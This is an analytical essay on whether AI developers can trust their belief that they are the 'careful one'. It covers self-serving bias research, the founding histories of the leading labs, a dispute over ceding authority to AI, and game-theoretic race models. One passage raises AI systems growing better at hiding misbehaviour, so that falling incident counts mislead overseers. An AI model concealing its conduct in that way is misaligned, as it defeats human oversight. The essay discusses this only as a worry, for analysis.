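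*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives Rotblat's decision as a possible example of a general problem, but acknowledges that it may be too soon to say whether he chose wrongly. This problem arises when several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement of the common good. The step goes ahead if even one of them favours it, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate of the step's value. The more people there are, the more likely it is that someone greatly overestimates that value.

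Suppose an action has a true value of −1, so nobody should take it. Each agent estimates the value with a random error that has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and acts if its estimate is above zero. Each agent then has a probability *p* of about 16% of acting wrongly. Even if no agent is selfish or biased, the probability that at least one of *N* independent agents acts wrongly is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is about 50% for four agents, 58% for five and 82% for ten.

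Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, and call this the principle of conformity. The agents could pool their evidence, hold a vote, or each ask what they would conclude if they were the only one in favour. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally common, agents who can't communicate should act only if their estimate of the action's value is above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four. One objection is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom a vote would have stopped. Bostrom and colleagues reply that mavericks' successes may just be easier to remember than their failures.

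A vote among those able to carry out a project may also exclude people who decided early on that it was a bad idea and so never acquired the means. For example, a vote among the leading AI companies would leave out everyone who declined to start an AI company because they thought it too dangerous.

Tan treats the saviour premium as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but in Bostrom and colleagues' model an action has the same value whoever takes it, while the would-be saviour cares about little except who takes it. So the curse applies most directly to a decision such as publishing a dangerous technique, which has the same effect whichever company does it.

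Suppose five developers are equally safe, and each independently makes an honest but rough estimate of how it compares with the others. Each is as likely to rank itself above the rest as below. There is a 97% chance that at least one thinks it is safer, but only about a 3% chance that all five do. Honest error therefore easily explains why some developer thinks it is the careful one. To explain why every developer does, the errors have to lean in each developer's own favor, or the developers that conclude they are less safe have to drop out.

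### Do people lean in their own favour?

People's tendency to rate themselves above their peers is one of the better documented in psychology. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) combined 124 published articles in which people compared themselves with an average peer, covering 291 separate samples and 965,307 people. On average, participants rated themselves 0.78 standard deviations above the peer, close to the 0.8 that psychologists conventionally call large. The effect was 0.89 for personality traits and 0.51 for abilities. Five very large samples supplied about 95% of the participants, but excluding them barely changed the result. Even under the harshest assumption about unpublished studies, the effect was still 0.50.

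A company that claims to be careful is mostly claiming a trait rather than an ability. *On being better than average in values* (2026) notes that earlier research found the bias strongest for attributes that are subjective, abstract, moral and personally important. Carefulness is all of these, whereas how well a model writes code is much easier to check. This may be why companies find it easier to admit that a rival has the better model than that a rival is more responsible.

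Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, tried to work out how much of this self-flattery is irrational. Their 270 participants, recruited online, rated themselves and the average person from 1 to 7 on 30 traits, ten each for morality, competence and sociability. In the slightly larger sample from which the 270 came, the mean ratings for trustworthiness were 6.10 for oneself and 4.30 for the average person. For honesty, they were 5.93 and 4.44.

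Some of that difference is reasonable, because people know less about strangers than about themselves and so may rate strangers nearer the middle of the scale. To allow for this, Tappin and McKay measured how similar the participants' self-ratings were. They used that similarity to calculate how highly people could rate themselves and still be consistent with how they rated others, and counted anything above that as irrational.

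The gap between how participants rated their own morality and how they rated other people's had an effect size of 1.34, and the irrational part of that gap had an effect size of 1.11. On this measure, 90% of participants irrationally inflated their own morality, compared with 81% for competence and 50% for sociability. Nearly all of them said they were honest and fair, but hardly any said the same of most other people. If five companies behaved like five people drawn from this sample, there would be about a 59% chance that all five would irrationally inflate their own morality.

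A role can bias people even when they have only just been given it. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) reviews experiments in which participants were randomly assigned to be plaintiff or defendant, read the same case file, and predicted what a judge had awarded. Their predictions and their views of a fair settlement tended to favour their own side, and the disagreement caused negotiations to fail. Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information, and report that correcting it made agreement more likely.

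Professional training doesn't seem to remove self-serving bias. Stark and Milyavsky summarise earlier research as showing that lawyers and law students are prone to overconfidence and self-serving judgements of fairness when they act for a client. Their own study randomly assigned 468 students from twelve American law schools to represent one side in a simulated injury case. The head of an AI company is in a similar position, but for much longer and with far more at stake.

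### How far does this carry over to companies?

The bias probably runs in the same direction among AI developers, but the sizes measured in these studies do not carry over. Nearly all of this research concerns individuals. The closest thing to evidence about organisations is a field study, described by Babcock and Loewenstein, of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. It found the same self-serving judgements of fairness. Union officials and school boards have years of experience and real money at stake, so the study suggests that the effect is not limited to laboratory experiments. But judging a fair wage is very different from estimating the chance that an AI system will escape control.

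Companies also compare themselves with particular competitors. Zell and colleagues left out studies in which people compared themselves with one or a few specific others, so we can't infer from their estimate of 0.78 how Anthropic's staff would rank Anthropic against OpenAI. Researchers move between the leading companies and have some idea of how each one works, which should make their comparisons more accurate, but those who left an employer on bad terms may judge it too harshly.

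A flattering self-image also doesn't reliably make people behave worse. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* describes the earlier evidence as inconsistent. In some experiments, feeling morally superior made no difference to behaviour, and in others, people behaved better after being made to feel superior. So a company that overrates its virtue may still run its safety tests properly. The damage comes through the decision to race, which depends directly on how the company compares itself with its rivals.

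A small error in a developer's estimate of its own risk could be enough to make it join the race. If a new entrant adds one point to the risk in the three-way race, joining seems justified to a developer that believes its own risk is just over three points lower than its rivals'. A developer whose true risk is 30% would join if it estimated that risk at 26%. Probably no one can currently estimate such a risk to within four points, even without bias.

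Distrusting competitors can also be sensible. Tappin and McKay point out that trusting a dishonest person may do more harm than suspecting an honest one, so people may be wise to assume the worst of strangers. A developer could defend its low opinion of its rivals on the same grounds. But if every developer does so, they will all race against competitors who are less dangerous than they suppose.

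A developer that overrates its own carefulness may not find out, as a company in most other businesses eventually would, because evidence about misalignment can be misleading. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* describes an imagined argument in which one speaker wants to build a bigger model and has a chart showing that worrying incidents are becoming steadily rarer. A colleague answers that the AI systems may only have become better at not getting caught. The chart would look the same whether the systems had become safer or better at hiding, but the speaker who already thinks of the company as careful finds it reassuring.

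### Who stays and what they are paid to believe

Staff departures can make a company more confident that it is careful, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a company has 100 employees, half of whom doubt that it is as careful as it claims. In a year, half of the doubters and a tenth of the believers leave. That leaves 25 doubters and 45 believers, so the share of believers has risen from 50% to 64%. After another year of departures at the same rates, it is about 76%. New recruits would raise it further if they chose the company because of its reputation for safety.

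These numbers are invented, but people do leave, as both heads of OpenAI's Superalignment team did. Departures are hard to interpret because people leave AI companies for many reasons, and turnover at OpenAI has been high overall. Some safety researchers say they disagree with much of what their employer does but stay because they can do useful work there. An outsider can't easily tell a company full of such people from one whose staff have persuaded themselves that it is the careful one. A doubter who leaves may also found a competitor, which adds another company that thinks it is the careful one.

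A developer also benefits from believing that it is the careful one. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a company known for responsibility may find it easier to recruit. This gives the company a reason to believe in its own carefulness, since sincere people make the best recruiters. Investors need the company to keep competing more than they need it to be careful, and the careful-developer argument gives worried staff a reason to go along.

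Employees usually hold shares as well. In the same interview, Rob Wiblin told Karnofsky that someone could join a company with reasonable views about the risks of racing and end up with millions of dollars at stake. Wiblin put the Karnofsky family's own stake at tens, conceivably hundreds, of millions. Karnofsky called this "a totally legitimate concern" and said people shouldn't trust him. He said he had never cared about money, but didn't expect anyone to take his word for it. He also thought ideology and personal history distort people's views in much the same way, which is true of the companies' critics too.

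Karnofsky's most damaging concession, in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, is that a lab's leaders can nearly always argue for moving fast now to "stay relevant so we can do good later." The argument lasts because each part of it is usually true. Today's model probably won't end the world. A company that falls behind does lose money, staff and influence, and it will need all three later. So at any given moment, slowing down seems to give up something valuable for very little. A careful company and a careless one can both reason this way for years and do much the same things, so neither can tell from its own conduct which it is. The argument no longer holds once the systems become truly dangerous, but by then the company has spent years hiring and promoting people who found it convincing.

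Karnofsky has since defended the attempt, telling 80,000 Hours that trying to win the race in order to do more good than others would is legitimate but "a very thin line to walk." A few years earlier he was unsure whether a company could compete at the frontier and still put safety first. By July 2025 he thought Anthropic was doing so, but he added that this might not last. He was working there by then, so the evidence on self-assessment gives reason to discount his judgement, though it could still be correct.

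### Could one of them be right?

Some developers may still be less dangerous than others, even if they all consider themselves the careful one. They differ in how they test models, how much they spend on safety and what they have refused to release, and those differences probably affect the risk. If one developer really poses a 15% risk and the others 30%, its entry lowers the overall risk whenever *r* is below 5, even if its rivals say the same about themselves. But a company's belief that it is the careful one is almost no evidence that it is. If all five companies in a field believe this and at most one is right, an outsider who knows only that should give the average company at most a 20% chance of being right. A higher estimate would need evidence from the company's record or from people who have inside access and no stake in the company.

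Karnofsky's main reply, which he also gives in the playbook, is that most people building AI are indifferent to the risk and would race anyway. He told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic's competitors would be delighted if it dropped out, since they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to be at the frontier. If everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, he would expect only a slight slowdown. He would welcome the slowdown in itself but thinks the overall effect would be bad.

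A company that sees no danger doesn't need the careful-developer argument as an excuse, so spreading the argument can't make that company behave worse. A developer that worries about catastrophe also has good reason to think it is safer than one that doesn't. If rivals really posed a 45% risk of catastrophe and the careful developer 15%, joining the three-way race would lower the overall risk by 10 percentage points, before counting any effect on haste.

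But the reply fits some competitors much better than others. Tan opens the paper with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. Signing a statement takes little effort, and those three may worry to very different degrees. Still, it's hard to say that the leaders of the field have never believed in the danger. They are the people the careful-developer argument appeals to, and they are the best placed to act on it.

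It is also unclear whether the indifferent companies could keep up the pace alone. One participant in the online argument about Anthropic guessed that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, powerful AI would arrive five to ten years later, because almost everyone else copies them. Chinese developers are only a short way behind, which shows that they can follow quickly but is weaker evidence of how fast they would go with nobody to follow. If the guess is even roughly right, the worried companies together cause much of the speed that each blames on the others.

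A belief can be both convenient and true. A developer with a conflict of interest should move towards what a well-informed person without the stake would think, and that person might agree with the developer. Moving further than that would also be an error. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. When any one member of a group can spoil something worthwhile, the most pessimistic member decides whether it happens. A developer that quits only because it can't trust its own good opinion of itself may be making the same mistake as that member.

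Leaders who worry about fooling themselves are more likely to take Wasil's objection seriously than leaders who don't. If they respond by leaving the race, the leaders who remain will be less reflective on average. This is probably the best argument against treating the objection as a reason for any one company to quit. It gives much less support to what companies usually do instead, which is to acknowledge the objection, decide that it applies mainly to their competitors, and carry on.

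## Which developers have claimed the role?

Several of today's leading AI companies began because their founders did not trust an earlier one. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and the best-known founders of xAI and Safe Superintelligence had helped start it. This looks a lot like Akash Wasil's fear that every company would think it could be the careful one, although some important developers have never made that claim.

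A developer fits the prediction if its founders thought they would build powerful AI more safely than the people already building it, and said so publicly or privately.

| Developer | Start | Earlier developer its founders distrusted | What it builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | None, though they were wary of Google as a buyer | Google's Gemini models |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Google, including DeepMind | ChatGPT and the GPT models |
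| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | The Claude models |
| xAI | 2023 | OpenAI and Google | The Grok models |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | OpenAI, by implication | Superintelligence, its only announced aim |

### DeepMind and the terms of its sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London when hardly any company was openly trying to build general AI, so they had no careless competitor to point to. They did worry about the danger, and Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century.

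DeepMind's founders became more guarded when Google offered to buy the company, which it did in 2014. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor who had not seen the negotiations himself, said that as far as he knew Google's offer was not the highest. He thought DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral board to oversee ethics and safety, according to an article on the Oxford Martin School's website. Hassabis also sold on condition that Google would not give the military unrestricted use of the technology, according to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a 2026 commentary on Google's later deal with the US Department of War. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former researcher describes asking senior people to help hold the company to its commitment on autonomous weapons, which nearly all of them declined to do.

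DeepMind's founders tried to make a larger company careful by agreement. A year after the sale, another group decided that Google needed a competitor.

### OpenAI's answer to Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages released through a lawsuit and by OpenAI itself. It contains the core of the case for a careful developer, more than seven years before Karnofsky published his version.

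A month later Altman proposed that the new organisation should aim to create the first general AI and treat safety as a "first-class requirement". Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world whenever that was unclear. Musk agreed to all of it. In November Altman planned a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of anything that might endanger humanity.

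Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its founding purpose as a nonprofit. Evidence submitted before the trial showed that he and Altman had agreed in 2015 to build AI more responsibly than the companies controlled by Google's founders and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk testified that OpenAI grew out of a conversation in which he told Google's co-founder Larry Page about his fears and Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) also reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, responded by telling the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and now ran a competing company.

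Musk was seeking more than $150 billion in damages when he gave that testimony, so it deserves some suspicion. His emails from long before the lawsuit are better evidence, and they support his main point. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He worried about who would control powerful AI at least as much as he worried about an accident. Karnofsky's careful developer is mainly meant to protect against misalignment, so OpenAI's founders were making a related but not identical claim.

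OpenAI's promise to share its research was also meant to help it recruit. In January 2016 a correspondent, unnamed in the published version, warned Musk that giving AI research away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, answered that it would make sense to become less open as powerful AI came closer. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the finished technology, and that sharing all the science was the right strategy for now because it helped recruitment. Musk replied "Yup".

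### How the claim became a case for growth

By 2017 the founders were using the goal of safe AI to argue for more capabilities work, a use that Wasil later worried about. In July Sutskever listed what OpenAI would have to do to be in the business of building safe general AI, and the list included no safety measures. OpenAI needed the best results in the field every year, 5,000 specialised training chips as soon as possible (up from 600), 200 staff by January 2020 (up from 55), and an "overwhelming hardware advantage".

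This required far more money than donors seemed likely to give, and the founders began negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted initial control of it. In September Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, sent him an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* also describes. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and that he feared Hassabis might create one. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become the dictator. They asked Altman whether general AI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that the prospect of money within two or three years had led them to avoid the question of control.

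Less than two years after OpenAI's launch, its founders were asking the same questions about each other that they had asked about Google. Musk cut off funding until the others committed to staying, and OpenAI remained a nonprofit for the time being. An aide told Musk that "Holden" (presumably Karnofsky, who was then on OpenAI's board) was irked by the for-profit plan and might offer more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit.

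In January 2018 Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google. Brockman replied that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground". To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit and put increasing effort into safety, since "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He said OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. He also proposed growing from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. He believed OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years.

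This seems to mix conviction and strategy. Brockman was writing privately to a co-founder, so he had little reason to feign concern for safety, but he was also trying to keep a major donor. Musk left the board the following month.

In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), so the trial did not settle what the founders had meant.

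### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI's early leaders recognized that another developer might turn out to be the careful one. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race without time for safety precautions. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would be decided case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

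The clause was unusual because it committed a developer to giving up its place in the race. Of everything in these founding documents, it comes closest to answering Wasil's objection. If several developers had made the same promise and trusted one another, the others would have joined whichever was in the lead.

The clause also had an obvious weakness, because OpenAI would decide whether the other project was careful enough and how close it was to success. Companies that distrusted each other would need the clause most, but they would not think it applied. A developer that stayed ahead would never have to use it. The Charter also gave OpenAI a reason to stay ahead, since it held that the company had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities to deal with AGI's effects on society, and that advocating policy and safety would not be enough.

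OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in 2023, still cited the clause as part of a structure meant to give the company the right incentives. The principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside for anyone, including a more careful competitor, according to *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026). They do envisage working with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. Altman had written on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy is to share the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. His argument about shared power goes back to 2015. OpenAI had also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement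 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

### Leaving OpenAI to do better

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president for research when he and six senior colleagues resigned in late 2020. They founded Anthropic early the next year, and seven more OpenAI staff soon joined them. One person who spoke to Amodei at the time told TIME that Amodei distrusted OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. When the magazine asked him in 2024, Amodei talked about how much Anthropic's founders trusted one another and declined to comment on whether he had distrusted others at OpenAI.

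Safety was probably only part of the reason for the departure. A Wall Street Journal account carried by To Vima attributes it partly to personal grievances and disputes over power and credit. People who have fallen out with colleagues have an extra reason to find them irresponsible, and this applies to Musk as much as to Amodei.

Anthropic's founders set out to build a company that could put safety ahead of profit when it had to. They made it a public benefit corporation, whose board may legally weigh a social mission against investors' returns. They also created a trust whose members hold no shares but can elect and remove some of the directors. In the summer of 2022 the company finished training its first Claude model, and Amodei held it back because he feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Holding Claude back probably cost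 Anthropic billions of dollars, which makes it stronger evidence of sincerity than anything in a founding document.

Amodei disputes that Anthropic casts itself as the hero. He told TIME that the company wanted to move the whole field to a point where "everyone can be the good guy." In his November 2026 essay, he describes the "race to the top" as the theory behind Anthropic's founding. Under this theory, competitors would adopt Anthropic's methods and practices, making the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. He adds that the phrase is not a call to beat careless developers to powerful AI.

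Anthropic's theory differs from the one in Altman's 2015 email because the benefit is supposed to come from influencing competitors rather than beating them. But it still depends on Anthropic being more responsible than the rest, since otherwise following its example would be no improvement. Amodei also acknowledges that the approach works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. On a fair reading, Anthropic has claimed the role, though in a gentler form than most.

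Outsiders disagree about how sincere Anthropic is. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of scaring people to shape regulation in its favour. Albergotti (2025), who had covered technology companies for years, judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that the company's leaders "aren't faking it". Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator cited in the same article, also thinks the staff are sincere, but considers their sincerity part of the problem. He argued that if people who are so worried are building AI, it seems all right for anyone to build it.

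Musk helped start OpenAI because he distrusted Google, and in 2023 he started xAI because he distrusted them both. He set up xAI in March, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In a television interview in April, he accused OpenAI of training AI to lie and promised a "truth-seeking" alternative. He argued that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because humans are an interesting part of it. His claim to be safer than the existing developers rests on this theory about what an AI should want, and he did not promise to move more slowly than they did.

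Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. He had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and then said he regretted it. The new company's launch statement promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure could not distort the work. This seems to be a criticism of OpenAI, though the statement did not name it. The statement also said that the company would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, which does not by itself show how it would behave differently from the developers its founders had left.

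### Developers that did not make the claim

Zuckerberg used to mock fears of an AI catastrophe, which he thought far-fetched and much less likely than disasters from disease or violence. A 2016 email from a New York Times assistant, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, asked Musk to respond to Zuckerberg's description of his fears as "hysterical". Zuckerberg's company had been running an AI research laboratory since 2013, so it can't have needed the careful-developer argument to get started.

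Zuckerberg now presents Meta's approach as the safe one. In July 2026 he argued that giving everyone access to "personal superintelligence" would keep a few companies and governments from controlling the future, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Meta is the clearest case of a developer that added a safety claim to capabilities work already under way. But his argument concerned concentrated power, and he did not say that Meta would take more care over misalignment than its competitors.

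China's leading developers fit the prediction worst. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with the goal of building general AI. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he explained the company's purpose mainly in terms of curiosity and national contribution, saying that China had followed others' innovations for too long and should start producing its own. DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments that December, and Zhipu had joined an international set in Seoul earlier in the year. These were promises to take precautions, but no major Chinese developer seems to have begun by claiming to be safer than everyone else.

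American founders have more often cited China as the competitor to fear. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about Beijing's AI plans and wrote that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, which was perhaps another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a path from nonprofit to for-profit company to government project. In his 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that one reason not to stop is the danger of authoritarian states building AI first.

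### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

By the summer of 2026, the three leading developers publicly agreed on much. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published detailed proposals calling for regulation of frontier AI within five weeks of one another. In November, their companies disagreed on a different test of responsibility, whether people should ever let AI systems make important decisions for them.

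Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their reasoning is that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it do so may be irrational or even wrong. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, though he did not name Anthropic. Altman, who also did not name Anthropic, had said earlier in the month that curing cancer in return for losing all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*.

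Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that the case against them applies equally to government by AI. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces much of his post, in which he distinguishes AI governing society from AI driving a car or designing a drug. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported that Amodei also accused unnamed chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because, in his view, they talked about human control while building much the same products as everyone else. Axios stood by its story.

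Amodei's distinction accounts for some of the remarks that Mills collected. In February, Amodei told The New York Times that people would want to turn things over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." They could do that with self-driving cars and still have elected governments. The distinction is harder to square with a passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. That is close to governing, although he offered it as one possibility and suggested that human values might guide it. The report about Anthropic's employees comes from unnamed people, so outsiders can't tell how many employees hold the view.

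Castro points out that the leaders' positions may be closer than their rhetoric suggests. Altman and Amodei both want humans to stay in charge, and both are building systems that do more and more on their own. Amodei accepted that limits may be needed on AI building its own successors, but did not say where they should be. In its stock market filing, Anthropic told investors that each new Claude speeds up development of the next.

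The argument also made it easier for each company to consider itself the responsible one, because the companies were no longer judging responsibility by the same measure. Anthropic can cite its safety research and its willingness to slow down, while Meta and OpenAI can cite wide access and their defence of human agency. Musk expects people to end up "like pet Labradors" beside superintelligent machines, and has backed technology to connect brains to computers so that people can keep up. Each leader can rank his own company first by the measure he prefers without showing that it is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

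### How many fit the prediction?

Five American developers are arguably at or near the frontier: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each began by claiming to be safer than an existing developer. DeepMind fits this pattern only partly, because its founders feared the technology but had no rival to compare themselves with. Meta and the main Chinese developers don't fit it. Safe Superintelligence fits it very well but has not shown that it is at the frontier.

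Wasil's prediction therefore held for most of the leading American companies, but not for every company. OpenAI and Anthropic already existed when Wasil wrote, so they can't count as successful predictions. Of the companies founded afterwards, xAI and Safe Superintelligence claimed to be the careful project, and DeepSeek did not.

The three American companies that fit made the claim before they began their own capabilities work. It was a reason for founding the companies rather than a later excuse for what they had built. But Amodei and Sutskever had both spent years making AI more powerful at OpenAI before they left to do it more carefully.

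Wasil also predicted that companies would use the belief to justify more capabilities work. The best private evidence of this is Sutskever's 2017 list and the emails around it at OpenAI. But OpenAI is the only one of these companies whose founders' early emails became public on such a scale through a lawsuit, so the lack of similar messages from Anthropic or xAI is very weak evidence about what their founders wrote to each other.

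## Is a race safer when the careful developer is ahead?

In most formal models of an AI race, a developer can be cautious when it has a long lead but not when a rival is close. This supports only half of the careful-developer strategy, which also assumes that it matters who leads. Most of the models can't test that assumption because all their developers fear catastrophe equally. (Tan's Saviour's Trap is an exception, since it depends on players disagreeing about whose system is riskier.) Experiments in which people and language models play simplified races have a similar problem.

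### How a lead makes room for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.7, the winner's AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

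A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team, whereas letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore won't try to overtake as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. If the leader chose a higher *s*, the second team would cut its safety enough to win.

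With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.8 lowers that chance to 20%. If the top two teams are tied, disaster is certain. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level that a lead of 0.3 allows, which lowers the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%.

Armstrong and colleagues find the average risk by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The table uses their formulas with μ set to 1.5, which makes the range of capabilities 1.5 times what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

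| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability, even its own | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Hostility between teams raises the risk in every case. Adding teams usually raises it too, partly because the top two are then likely to be closer. The risk is lowest when no team knows where it stands in the race, because a team that learns it has a close rival has a reason to cut its precautions. This is a difficulty for a strategy that requires the careful developer to know how far ahead it is.

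### What if the teams are not equally careful?

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and the same view of disaster. They mention different levels of enmity as a possible refinement but do not analyze it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that they also assume a disaster affects everyone equally. A leader in this model is cautious because of its position, so any other team with the same lead would behave the same way.

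A small change to the model lets the teams differ in how much they fear a disaster. Let *d* be how bad a disaster would be for a team, compared with how good success would be. The original model has *d* = 0. The second team now holds back as long as the leader's safety is no more than Δ(1 + *d*)/*e*, where *d* and *e* are the second team's fear and enmity. The leader's own fear doesn't appear in the formula.

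In this example, the lead is 0.3, the enmity is 1, and *d* is 1 for a careful team and 0 for a careless one.

| Leader | Second team | Most safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster if it uses all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careless | 0.3 | 70% |
| Careless | Careful | 0.6 | 40% |
| Careful | Careful | 0.6 | 40% |

This seems to contradict the strategy, because the race is safer when the careful team is second than when it is first. A careful second team won't take large risks to get ahead, so the leader has less need to hurry.

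But the last column assumes that every leader takes all the precautions its lead allows. In the model, even a careless team does this, because it wants its AI to succeed and the only drawback of precautions is lost speed. Real precautions also cost money, and a company that doesn't believe in the danger has little reason to pay for them. If the careless leader in the second row took only half the precautions its lead allows, the chance of disaster would return to 70%.

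So the size of the lead and the runner-up's attitude determine how cautious a leader can be without losing the race, and the leader's own carefulness determines how much of that room for caution it uses. Putting the careful developer in front helps most if the alternative is a leader indifferent to the danger, who would not use the lead to be more cautious.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each chooses between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing to put safety first. When the two are nearly level, both race unless they think a catastrophe would be extremely bad. When the gap is larger, the frontrunner may pause because it is likely to win anyway, but the laggard still races because it has a small chance of overtaking, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".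 The two states again consider a catastrophe equally bad, so this model can't show how a more careful leader would change the outcome.

### Safe and unsafe steps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which players start level and choose safe or unsafe development in each round. Safe development slightly reduces a player's payoff and advances the player by one step. Unsafe development avoids that reduction and advances the player by *s* steps, but a player who always chooses it loses everything with probability *p*. Over time, players copy whichever strategy earns more.

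If the prize is large and close, two safe players share it, while two unsafe players reach it *s* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. When *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, everyone is therefore better off if all play safe. But a safe player who meets an unsafe one wins no prize, so safe play takes over only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

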